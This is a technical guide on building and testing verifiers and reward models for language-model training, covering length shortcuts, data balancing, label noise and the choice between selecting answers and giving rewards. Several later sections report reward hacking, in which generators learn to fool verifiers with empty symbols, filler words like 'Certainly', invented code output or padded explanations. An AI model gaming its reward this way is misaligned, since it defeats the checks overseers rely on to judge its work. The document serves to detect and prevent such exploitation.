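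Text from an editing model may be recognisable by its style. Xin (2026), in *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut*, looked for such traces in 700,000 multiple-choice questions in which the correct option comes from a real document and a language model wrote the wrong ones. A classifier that used only five surface statistics, such as the share of rare words, separated real from generated options with a score of 0.562, where 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.584 in mathematics but 0.416, below chance, in code. Xin inspected ten code questions and found that every wrong option differed from the correct one by a single token.

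Xin also trained two small models to answer the questions, one on the original options and one on options that had all been rewritten in the same way. The model trained on the originals was no more easily misled by the style of the wrong options than the other. This is weak evidence that traces are harmless, because both models had barely learned the task, and a well-trained verifier may use different cues. After 60 training steps, they answered only 28% to 30% of the original questions correctly, and guessing gives 25%.

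The safest remedy is to pass correct and wrong solutions through the same rewriting model, as Xin did for the comparison. For code, Xin had the model change only variable names, comments and formatting, since a full paraphrase might fix the error. Whatever the subject, someone should check the labels again after the rewriting.

Sampled errors can have a recognisable source too. *Long Listening Thoughts* (2026) compares synthetic wrong reasoning with wrong reasoning sampled from a model that answers questions about audio. The base model assigned its own wrong reasoning a negative log-likelihood of 0.767 (lower means more predictable), compared with 2.173 for the correct reasoning and 2.510 for the synthetic errors. A verifier built on that model could learn to reject text that resembles the model's own output without checking it for mistakes.

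Training on realistic errors may still fail to teach the intended skill. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) reports that injected errors covered nearly all the mistakes a model made in multiplication, but training on them didn't teach the model to correct itself. That model was solving problems, and a verifier might learn more from the same errors.

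### How many exceptions to add

Suppose the shorter solution is correct in 80 of every 100 training pairs, and the other 20 are exceptions. Adding 60 more exceptions gives 80 pairs of each kind, so length no longer predicts the label. The added pairs are then 60 of 160, or 37.5% of the final mix. In general, if the shorter solution is correct in a share *p* of the original pairs, the engineer needs to add 100(2*p* − 1) exceptions per 100 original pairs, which is a share 1 − 1/(2*p*) of the final mix. At *p* = 0.95, that means adding 90 exceptions, or 47% of the mix.

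The engineer could also balance the data by discarding ordinary pairs, but at *p* = 0.8 that would leave only 40 of the original 100. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) uses this kind of balanced sampling to counter a preference for long answers, and adds a length penalty.

Adding too many exceptions teaches the verifier to prefer long solutions. The next table uses the two-feature model to show the probability that a verifier gives to the shorter of two solutions when it has learned to use length but has not yet learned to check solutions. Ties are pairs of correct solutions of different lengths, labelled as equally good.

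| Added pairs as a share of the final mix | Exceptions added | Ties added | Length-matched pairs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 64% | 74% | 80% |
| 37.5% | 50% | 69% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 65% | 80% |

When added exceptions make up half of the training mix, the verifier gives the longer solution a 60% probability of being correct. If it could judge only by length, it would always choose the longer solution and be right on only 20% of the generator's ordinary output.

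Length-matched pairs carry no such risk, because their solutions are the same length and so can't push the weight on length in either direction. For the same reason, they don't undo a length preference that the verifier learns from the other pairs. They do strengthen the training signal for checking, raising its gradient from 0.32 to 0.39 when they make up 37.5% of the mix.

Training on pairs labeled as ties reduces a verifier's preference for shorter solutions without reversing it, because the loss on a tie is lowest when both solutions get the same score. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses tie labels to make reward models ignore surface features. It creates ties mainly by pairing two answers with a question that neither addresses. For a verifier, a correct solution and a padded copy of it would also make a suitable tie.

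A reasonable plan is to add exceptions until the data are close to balanced, and then add matched pairs and ties. There is no point in aiming for exactly 37.5%, because the share *p* is an estimate, with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points if it comes from 500 pairs. The added pairs should also cover the same range of length differences as the original pairs, although the two-feature model does not include the size of the difference. If solutions differ by 50 tokens in the original pairs and by 500 in the added exceptions, a network can learn to prefer the shorter solution except when the difference is very large.

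### Hard negatives with the wrong label

The last step of the procedure is to run the current verifier on new solutions and add the wrong ones that it scores highly. If the verifier follows length, these will mostly be short wrong solutions. If it has since learned to rely on style, they will be wrong solutions in the style it favors. The engineer therefore doesn't need to know the cue beforehand. *Hard Negative Sample–Augmented DPO Post-Training for Small Language Models* (Lu, Zhu and Yu, 2026) uses a related method to select confident, nearly correct solutions, but it trains a model that solves problems, so its results don't show how well this works for training a verifier.

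Mining also collects label errors. Suppose 1,000 solutions are labelled wrong, but 50 of them are correct. A verifier that gives high scores to 80% of correct solutions and 4% of wrong ones will pick out 40 of the mislabelled solutions and 38 that really are wrong. More than half of the mined set is mislabelled, compared with 5% of the original 1,000. If the verifier improves and gives high scores to only 1% of wrong solutions, the mislabelled share rises to about 80%. Further training on such a set teaches a good verifier to reject correct solutions.

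Error rates can be higher than 5%. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of 226,000 responses that automatic checkers had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct, and most often they had been rejected because the answer differed from the reference in language, format or notation. In another study, 16.4% of the answers that researchers had collected as wrong were right.

A program can recheck every mined solution in Countdown. For other tasks, the engineer can use a second method to compare the final answer with the reference, ask a stronger model, and have a person read a sample. A second model helps least where mistakes are most likely. One verifier that Gupta and Joshi describe rejected 0.6% of correct responses to the easiest quarter of problems and 49.0% to the hardest quarter. If a solution's label remains doubtful, it is better to leave the solution out than to label it incorrect.

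The same caution applies to untested candidates. In Bourigault's complete menus, an average of 2.2 to 3.4 commands worked at each place, depending on the source of the proofs, so treating the untried commands as failures would have produced many false labels.

Labels for single steps can also be wrong. A common method estimates whether a step is right by letting a model continue from it many times and counting how often the model reaches the correct answer. But a strong model may recover from a wrong step, and a weak one may fail after a right step. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) shows that these errors depend on the model that writes the continuations. Its method corrects some labels before training by looking for signs that the model corrected itself, and revises others during training.

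### Results from training with added or missing negatives

The best-controlled experiment on adding negative examples to training data concerns judges that compare an answer with a reference. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* that these judges often accept answers with no content. Qwen2.5-72B, a general-purpose language model, accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67% of the questions on one benchmark.

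Zhao and colleagues started from 160,000 labelled answers that another team had used to train a 7-billion-parameter judge. They had a language model write 20,000 new answers, kept only the first sentence of each, and labelled these fragments as wrong. They trained the same base model on all 180,000 examples. The next table shows how often each judge accepted four empty answers on NaturalReasoning, a set of open-ended questions.

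| Empty answer | Accepted without the added negatives (%) | Accepted with them (%) |
|---|---|---|
| A blank space | 11.5 | 0.1 |
| A colon | 11.0 | 2.9 |
| "Thought process:" | 10.9 | 2.0 |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 8.8 | 0.0 |

The added fragments didn't include any of the test phrases, so the judge had learned something more general than a list of those phrases. It agreed with GPT-4o on ordinary answers as much as the earlier judge did, so it hadn't become stricter about everything.

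But the added negatives and the test answers are all very short. A judge that had learned to reject anything below a certain length would pass this test too. Truncated answers would correct a verifier's preference for short solutions only in extreme cases. They wouldn't help the verifier choose between a complete correct solution and a slightly shorter wrong one.

*Aletheia* uses "negatives" in one experiment to mean the verifier's own mistaken judgements. Venkatkrishna and colleagues trained verifiers to pick the one fully correct program from a list of two to five. The verifier reasons in writing before naming its choice. The standard reinforcement learning method trained it on both its right and wrong choices, while an alternative called RAFT trained it only on the right ones. The lists included the same wrong programs under both methods.

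Leaving out the mistaken judgements lowered average accuracy by about 12.6 points for models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest model reached 32.3%, barely above the 32.1% expected from random choice. In the two larger models, the training reward levelled off or fell. On lists with nearly correct programs, though, the largest model lost only 1.6 points, and the two methods ranked the candidates about equally well. This is good evidence for letting a generative verifier learn from its mistakes, but it doesn't show which wrong solutions to train on.

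### Results from testing on other kinds of wrong solutions

Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested their verifiers on wrong programs that are harder to recognise. All of the verifiers trained on easy lists, in which the wrong programs pass at most half of the tests. In the hard lists, the wrong programs pass 70% to 90%. The table gives the percentage of lists on which the verifiers with the longest reasoning picked the correct program. Choosing at random would pick it 32.1% of the time.

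| Parameters | Easy lists, as in training | Easy lists, stronger generators | Easy lists, misleading edits | Hard lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 49.6 | 46.1 | 41.0 | 40.7 |
| 7 billion | 74.8 | 67.3 | 65.0 | 53.1 |
| 14 billion | 88.0 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 66.8 |

The misleading edits make wrong programs look better and correct ones look worse. The largest verifier loses about 4 points on these edits, about 4 when the generator changes, and 21 on nearly correct programs. Good performance on obvious errors is therefore weak evidence that a verifier will catch subtle ones.

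Hard lists may be difficult for any verifier, however it was trained. Venkatkrishna and colleagues didn't train on them, so we can't tell from their experiment how much of the gap training on harder negatives would close. More computation closed part of the gap. When they raised the limit on written reasoning during training from about 4,000 to 16,000 tokens, the largest verifier's score on the hard lists rose from 54.6% to 66.8%.

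The choice of wrong answers in a test can also change which verifier looks best. *When Video Verifier Scores Mislead* (Weng and Huang, 2026) studied existing models that judge statements about videos, without training any of them. In one task, an object moves under shuffled cups, and the model judges an account of where it was at each moment. When the wrong account started under the wrong cup, four models preferred the correct account in 85% to 96% of comparisons on the tasks that met the study's criteria. When the wrong account had the right start and end and differed only in between, they preferred the correct one in only 46% to 58% of comparisons, close to chance.

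Weng and Huang then used 400 natural videos with two kinds of wrong statement. Some denied that an event happened, and others kept the event but changed a detail. They compared eight verifiers by having four models each judge both directly and after written reasoning. Choosing the verifier that did best on denials always selected InternVL without reasoning, which was right 54.1% of the time on held-out statements with a changed detail. Choosing by results on changed details gave 63.0%, a gain of 8.9 points (95% interval 2.5 to 15.3).

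InternVL's results on denials came largely from a shortcut, since it judged 86.5% of them correctly with the video and 74.6% without it. Denials were also unlike most real mistakes. Of 100 wrong answers from another video model, 73 got a detail wrong and only 3 denied the event.

This affected selection among real answers. When that model wrote five answers per question, its first answer was right 44.0% of the time. When InternVL chose among the five, the chosen answer was right about 48% of the time. With Qwen, the direct verifier that did best on changed details, it was right about 53% of the time. Picking the verifier with the wrong test would have lost roughly half of the possible gain.

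A test set can mislead in the same way if its wrong solutions are mostly long failed searches, because a verifier that prefers shorter solutions can score well without checking them. Errors introduced by editing are useful for diagnosis, but the main test should contain errors that generators make themselves. *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark for judging solutions to recent mathematical olympiad problems, uses only naturally occurring mistakes by leading models.

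### What a statistical guarantee covers

Learning theory gives a precise reason why a good result on one set of solutions may not carry over. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2025), in *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, consider a learner that has to choose from a finite set of *H* possible verifiers, one of which is perfect. It sees random solutions with correct labels, including the place of the first error, and picks any verifier that fits them all. With probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen verifier's error rate is at most ε if the number of labelled solutions is at least

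(1/ε)(ln *H* + ln(1/δ)).

For a million possible verifiers, an error rate of 5% and a confidence of 99%, the formula gives 369 solutions. The proof is that a verifier with an error rate above ε fits all *n* examples with probability at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, and the formula makes *n* large enough that probably no such verifier fits them all.

The guarantee applies only to new solutions from the same distribution as the training examples. A shortcut that fails on 1% of those solutions satisfies the 5% limit, even if it would fail on half of another generator's solutions. Balcan and colleagues point out that the guarantee can also fail when a single generator adapts to the verifier's feedback. If the verifier reports an error in step 4 and the generator rewrites that step until the verifier accepts it, the final solution no longer comes from the original distribution.

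They therefore define a stronger goal, a "trustable" verifier, which for most problems accepts no faulty solution, wherever it comes from. The number of training problems needed still grows only with the logarithm of *H* if each problem has only a few reference solutions, the verifier needs to accept only those, and the number of possible reasoning steps is finite. If there are many correct solutions and the learner sees just one per problem, the number can grow in proportion to *H*, to something like a million instead of a few hundred. Even a trustable verifier's guarantee assumes that new problems come from the same distribution as the training problems.

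## Deciding whether the verifier can select answers or give rewards

When a verifier only selects answers, its scores don't affect what the generator writes. A verifier that scores answers by length can therefore stay useful as long as the generator, the problems and the sampling settings stay the same, as the length rule does on Korman's Countdown prompts. When the scores are used as rewards, each training step makes the generator more likely to write the kinds of text that score highly. It can then learn to write short wrong answers that it almost never wrote before, so that length no longer predicts correctness.

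In an invented example, half of a generator's answers to a problem are correct solutions of 100 tokens, 49% are failed searches of 300 tokens, and 1% are wrong guesses of 10 tokens. An engineer trains the generator with a reward that falls by 1 for every 100 tokens, and adds a penalty for moving away from the original generator. In the best mix under that penalty, each type of answer's share is its original share times exp(β × reward), rescaled so that the shares add up to 1. A larger β means a weaker penalty.

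| β | Correct solutions | Failed searches | Wrong guesses | Shortest of four answers is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 49% | 1% | 90% |
| 1 | 85% | 11% | 4% | 84% |
| 2 | 88% | 2% | 11% | 64% |
| 5 | 36% | 0% | 64% | 2% |
| 8 | 4% | 0% | 96% | 0% |

The generator improves at first because the failed searches disappear before the guesses dominate its output. An engineer who looked only at accuracy up to β = 2 would think the reward was working, although the length rule had already become much worse at selecting answers.

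Real training can produce a similar collapse. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a training run on a single example in which bare final answers received high rewards. The average response shrank from 510.7 tokens to 45.7 by step 58, mostly within the first 20 steps. Accuracy on math benchmarks fell later, so a sudden change in length can be an early warning.

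Some pressure towards brevity can be harmless or even helpful. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) reports that the accuracy of single answers doesn't simply rise or fall with their length. But developers who want shorter answers usually need to know which ones are correct. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), rewarding brevity only in correct answers gave higher accuracy than rewarding it in all answers. *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) reports that a simple length penalty often lowers accuracy even with that restriction. A verifier that follows length can't apply the restriction, because it rewards short wrong answers too.

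### The same verifier in both uses

In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs*, Hou (2026) degraded one verifier, a program that compares final answers with the reference answers in GSM8K, and measured the effect on both selection and training. One version reversed 10% of the program's verdicts at random. Another checked only whether the response had the required format.

In the selection test, a language model with one billion parameters wrote 32 answers to each of 512 questions. In the training test, the same model trained for 80 steps on each version of the reward, and Hou then tested it with exact verdicts on 1,319 other questions. The figures cover all questions, not only mixed prompts. Where a cell has two figures, they come from two training runs.

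| Verdicts | Accuracy of best-of-32 selection | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.772 | 0.444 |
| 10% reversed | 0.531 | 0.421 and 0.459 |
| Format only | 0.213 | 0.260 and 0.225 |
| No verifier | 0.209 | 0.183 |

When 10% of verdicts were reversed, selection kept 57% of the gain from exact verdicts, while the two training runs kept 91% and 106%. When 30% were reversed, selection's score fell to 0.287, well below the 0.455 from a majority vote.

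Random errors hurt selection because there are many wrong candidates to approve by mistake. Suppose only one of 32 answers is correct. A verifier that makes no errors always selects it. If 10% of the verdicts are reversed at random, the verifier also approves about three of the 31 wrong answers, and a random pick among the approved answers is right only 27% of the time.

In training, a correct answer still earns 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The errors largely average out over the 20,480 answers in a run. Hou argues that the training method also compensates for the smaller gap between these averages, because it rescales the rewards within each group of answers. It does so only approximately, since the reversals also add noise to each group. With 30% of the rewards reversed, the training runs kept 61% and 83% of the gain on a separate set of questions.

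The format check was nearly useless for selection because 94% of the original model's answers already had the right format. Training on the check raised that share to 97% but improved accuracy only a little.

Hou made only one training run with exact verdicts, and the errors came from a program, not a learned verifier. The result for reversed verdicts also doesn't show that training would tolerate a length rule, because a generator can learn to write shorter answers but not to predict which answers will benefit from a random error.

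### Why studies disagree about imperfect rewards

Two papers from 2026 argue that training can work well with an imperfect verifier. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write short programs and corrupted the test results that served as its reward. Each time a problem came up in the main experiment, they chose at random whether to reverse the results for the whole group of attempts at it. Reversing up to 20% of these groups left the average score within one percentage point of normal training, although the confidence intervals allow larger losses.

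Reversing a whole group reverses every comparison within it. With 20% of groups reversed, the average training signal still points in the right direction, at 60% of its original strength. Errors in individual attempts lowered the best score more. It was 0.864 with 10% of attempts reversed, compared with 0.891 when whole groups were reversed and 0.900 for normal training.

In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) used language models to judge medical, legal and financial answers against written criteria. Generators trained with one inexpensive judge, Gemma 4 26B, scored on average only one point below those trained with the best judge tested. A judge's agreement with stronger reference judges, measured by the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), didn't reliably predict how well training worked. On the hard medical questions, Gemma and Qwen3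 8B both had F1 scores of about 0.76. Training with Gemma worked well, but an 8-billion-parameter generator trained with Qwen3 8B ended up worse than before training.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) reach a more worrying conclusion in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. They distinguish random errors, which depend only on whether an answer is correct, from systematic errors, which depend on something else about the problem or the answer. They trained two models on sums of three to six decimal numbers and added different errors to an exact verifier. The table shows the percentage of correct answers after 500 training steps.

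| Added error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

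When the verifier systematically rejected a format, it mostly delayed learning, because the models could switch to another one. Systematically accepting wrong answers did lasting harm. When the verifier accepted answers containing "Certainly", the models added the word to mostly sound solutions and soon earned the reward almost every time, so better solutions would have earned little more. When it accepted answers containing "python", the models wrote code and invented its output, so training reinforced a way of answering that was usually wrong.

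The verifier's initial error rate didn't predict the final results. When Egashira and colleagues accepted approximate answers on only one side of the true value, the verifier made fewer errors at first, but the final results were worse. An error also affects training only if the generator produces outputs that trigger it. An instruction-tuned model that never wrote "python" learned almost normally with a verifier whose errors depended on that word.

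Their length test comes closest to a rule such as preferring shorter solutions. The verifier accepted every correct answer, plus any wrong answer whose length fell within a chosen interval. Most runs were only delayed, and in those the verifier accepted fewer than 30% of wrong answers throughout. Some runs levelled off too low, especially when the interval was wide or near 300, the length answers reached in normal training.

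The test probably understates the danger of a preference for short answers. A generator gains nothing by moving towards an interval until it lands inside, whereas a score that rises with brevity rewards any shortening. The verifier in the test also never penalised a correct answer for its length. None of these papers trains a generator with a learned verifier known to follow the length rule.

The difference between random and systematic errors explains much of the disagreement. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* used random errors, drawn anew each time, in its controlled experiments, and states that they don't represent persistent blind spots. When a model judge replaced the tests, the best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and only 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter judge. With the smaller judge, the reward kept rising while the true score fell.

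Random errors aren't always harmless, though. In a simple model that Gupta and Joshi describe, random errors multiply the training signal by 1 minus the sum of the false acceptance and false rejection rates. Reversing 30% of verdicts should therefore leave 40% of the signal and only slow learning, but in one study they cite, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at that error rate.

Accepting the same wrong answers every time doesn't always harm training either. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained a small model on programming tasks using their original tests, about three per task, which consistently accept some wrong programs. A second version was trained with about 105 other tests per task. The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 points, but the second version did only 0.20 points better on new tasks, and a loss of more than 0.75 points from using the weak tests was unlikely. The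 share of wrong programs that earned a reward didn't grow over 400 steps. Apparently, the model was rewarded for mistakes it already made and didn't learn to make them more often.

These results suggest that a false acceptance is most dangerous when, as with short wrong answers, the generator can easily produce more of the accepted answers and doing so competes with solving the problem.

In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) tried to detect such errors before training. Their models explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and an exact method could compute which facts mattered. One flawed verifier rewarded explanations for citing enough facts but didn't penalise irrelevant ones. A model trained on this verifier's score learned to cite nearly every fact. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell from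 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to 0.871.

Arunkumar and colleagues tested each verifier on specially written explanations, including padded ones, and counted how often it preferred the worse of two. They also recorded whether it scored too high or too low on average. Verifiers that often chose wrongly and scored too high lowered accuracy the most. The size of the drop varied greatly when they repeated the experiment with other models and software, so the test can identify a risky verifier but can't predict how much it will lower accuracy.

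### A trained verifier that stopped working

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that a verifier can be more accurate on a fixed test but behave worse in training. They fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model to decide whether a final answer matches a reference. On answers that a rule-based program had failed to recognise, its precision rose from 0.68 to 0.73 and its recall from 0.49 to 0.62. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter generator on mathematics problems, using the fine-tuned model to recheck answers the program rejected.

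After about 450 iterations, the reward jumped, while GPT-4o's independent grading of samples of the same answers showed true performance falling steeply. The generator had learned to write a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of meaningless text, which the verifier accepted. The same happened after about 400 steps on a second mathematics dataset and about 200 on a science dataset.

Huang and colleagues also tested several verifiers directly with answers designed to fool them. The table gives the percentage that each accepted.

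| Verifier | Empty symbols | Misleading openings | Exploited in mathematics training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 1.5B model | 23.6 | 21.7 | No |
| The same model after fine-tuning | 29.5 | 35.0 | Yes |
| xVerify-3B | 0.2 | 0.2 | No |

The original model was also easy to fool, but the generator didn't learn to exploit this during the run. A successful run is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a direct test. xVerify gives its verdict without writing reasoning, and Huang and colleagues recommend verifiers of this kind for rewards. But xVerify also differs from the other two in size and training data, so the comparison doesn't show that omitting the reasoning made it robust.

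### What to require before using the verifier

The next table lists acceptance criteria based on the earlier tests. The thresholds are based on judgement, and no study has validated them as a set.

| Test | To select answers from a fixed generator | To give rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed prompts | Beats the best trivial selector by at least two standard errors | The same |
| Problems where the shortest candidate is wrong | Record the result, but a low score is acceptable | About as accurate as on equally hard problems where the shortest is correct |
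| Padded correct solutions | No requirement | Still rank above wrong solutions |
| Errors of equal length | Lowers the score for the errors this generator commonly makes | Lowers the score for every kind of error tested |
| Blank, cut-off and meaningless answers | No requirement if the generator doesn't write them | Accepts fewer than 1% of each kind |
| Trial training run | Not needed | Reward and an independent measure of correctness rise together for the planned length of training |

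Suppose a verifier and the best trivial selector are tested on 500 mixed prompts. Only the verifier is right on 60 of them, and only the selector is right on 30. The verifier leads by 6 percentage points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so it passes. If a verifier is only as accurate as choosing the shortest candidate, the engineer can use the length rule directly and save the computation. A system that accepts any answer scoring above a threshold also needs a test on unmixed prompts.

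For rewards, the engineer should test each kind of bad answer separately, because a generator can raise its reward with any one kind that the verifier accepts. If the verifier accepts none of 300 blank answers, its true acceptance rate for blank answers is below 1% with 95% confidence. A verifier that gives scores instead of verdicts should rank bad answers below complete, correct solutions.

The trial run has to be long enough to reveal exploitation. A trial of 150 iterations would have missed it in all three runs that Huang and colleagues report. The independent measure can come from problems with known answers, even if the verifier will mainly reward answers to problems without known answers. The training reward can't be the independent measure. When Hou mistakenly used it for validation, the models trained on format appeared to be almost 100% accurate.

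If a verifier narrowly fails, occasionally using rewards from an exact verifier may help. Egashira and colleagues found that using the exact verifier once every ten steps mostly repaired the runs that had levelled off, but repairing the collapse with "python" required using it every second step.

### When to test again

A verifier used to select answers needs a new test whenever the generator, its prompt, its sampling temperature, its token limit or the type of problem changes, because any of these changes can weaken or reverse the link between length and correctness. It also needs one when more candidates are sampled, because a larger sample contains more wrong answers that the verifier scores highly. Between tests, the engineer can track without labels how often the verifier picks the shortest candidate and how long the chosen answers are.

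Training a generator on answers a verifier selected also counts as giving rewards, because the verifier then influences what the generator writes next. A verifier used this way has to meet the stricter criteria.

A verifier that gives rewards needs testing throughout training, on fresh answers from the current generator. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier that had no reference answers and rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% from a stronger one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that with a weak judge, the reward rose sharply while scores from a panel of reference judges levelled off, which is a pattern to watch for. With a stronger judge, the reward and the panel's scores stayed close together.

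The engineer should pause training if the gap between the reward and the independent measure widens at two checkpoints in a row, or if answer length changes abruptly without a gain in accuracy. Reading the answers with the highest rewards will often reveal the cause. Once the verifier has learned to reject the new wrong answers and has passed the full set of tests again, training can resume from a checkpoint saved before the gap opened.
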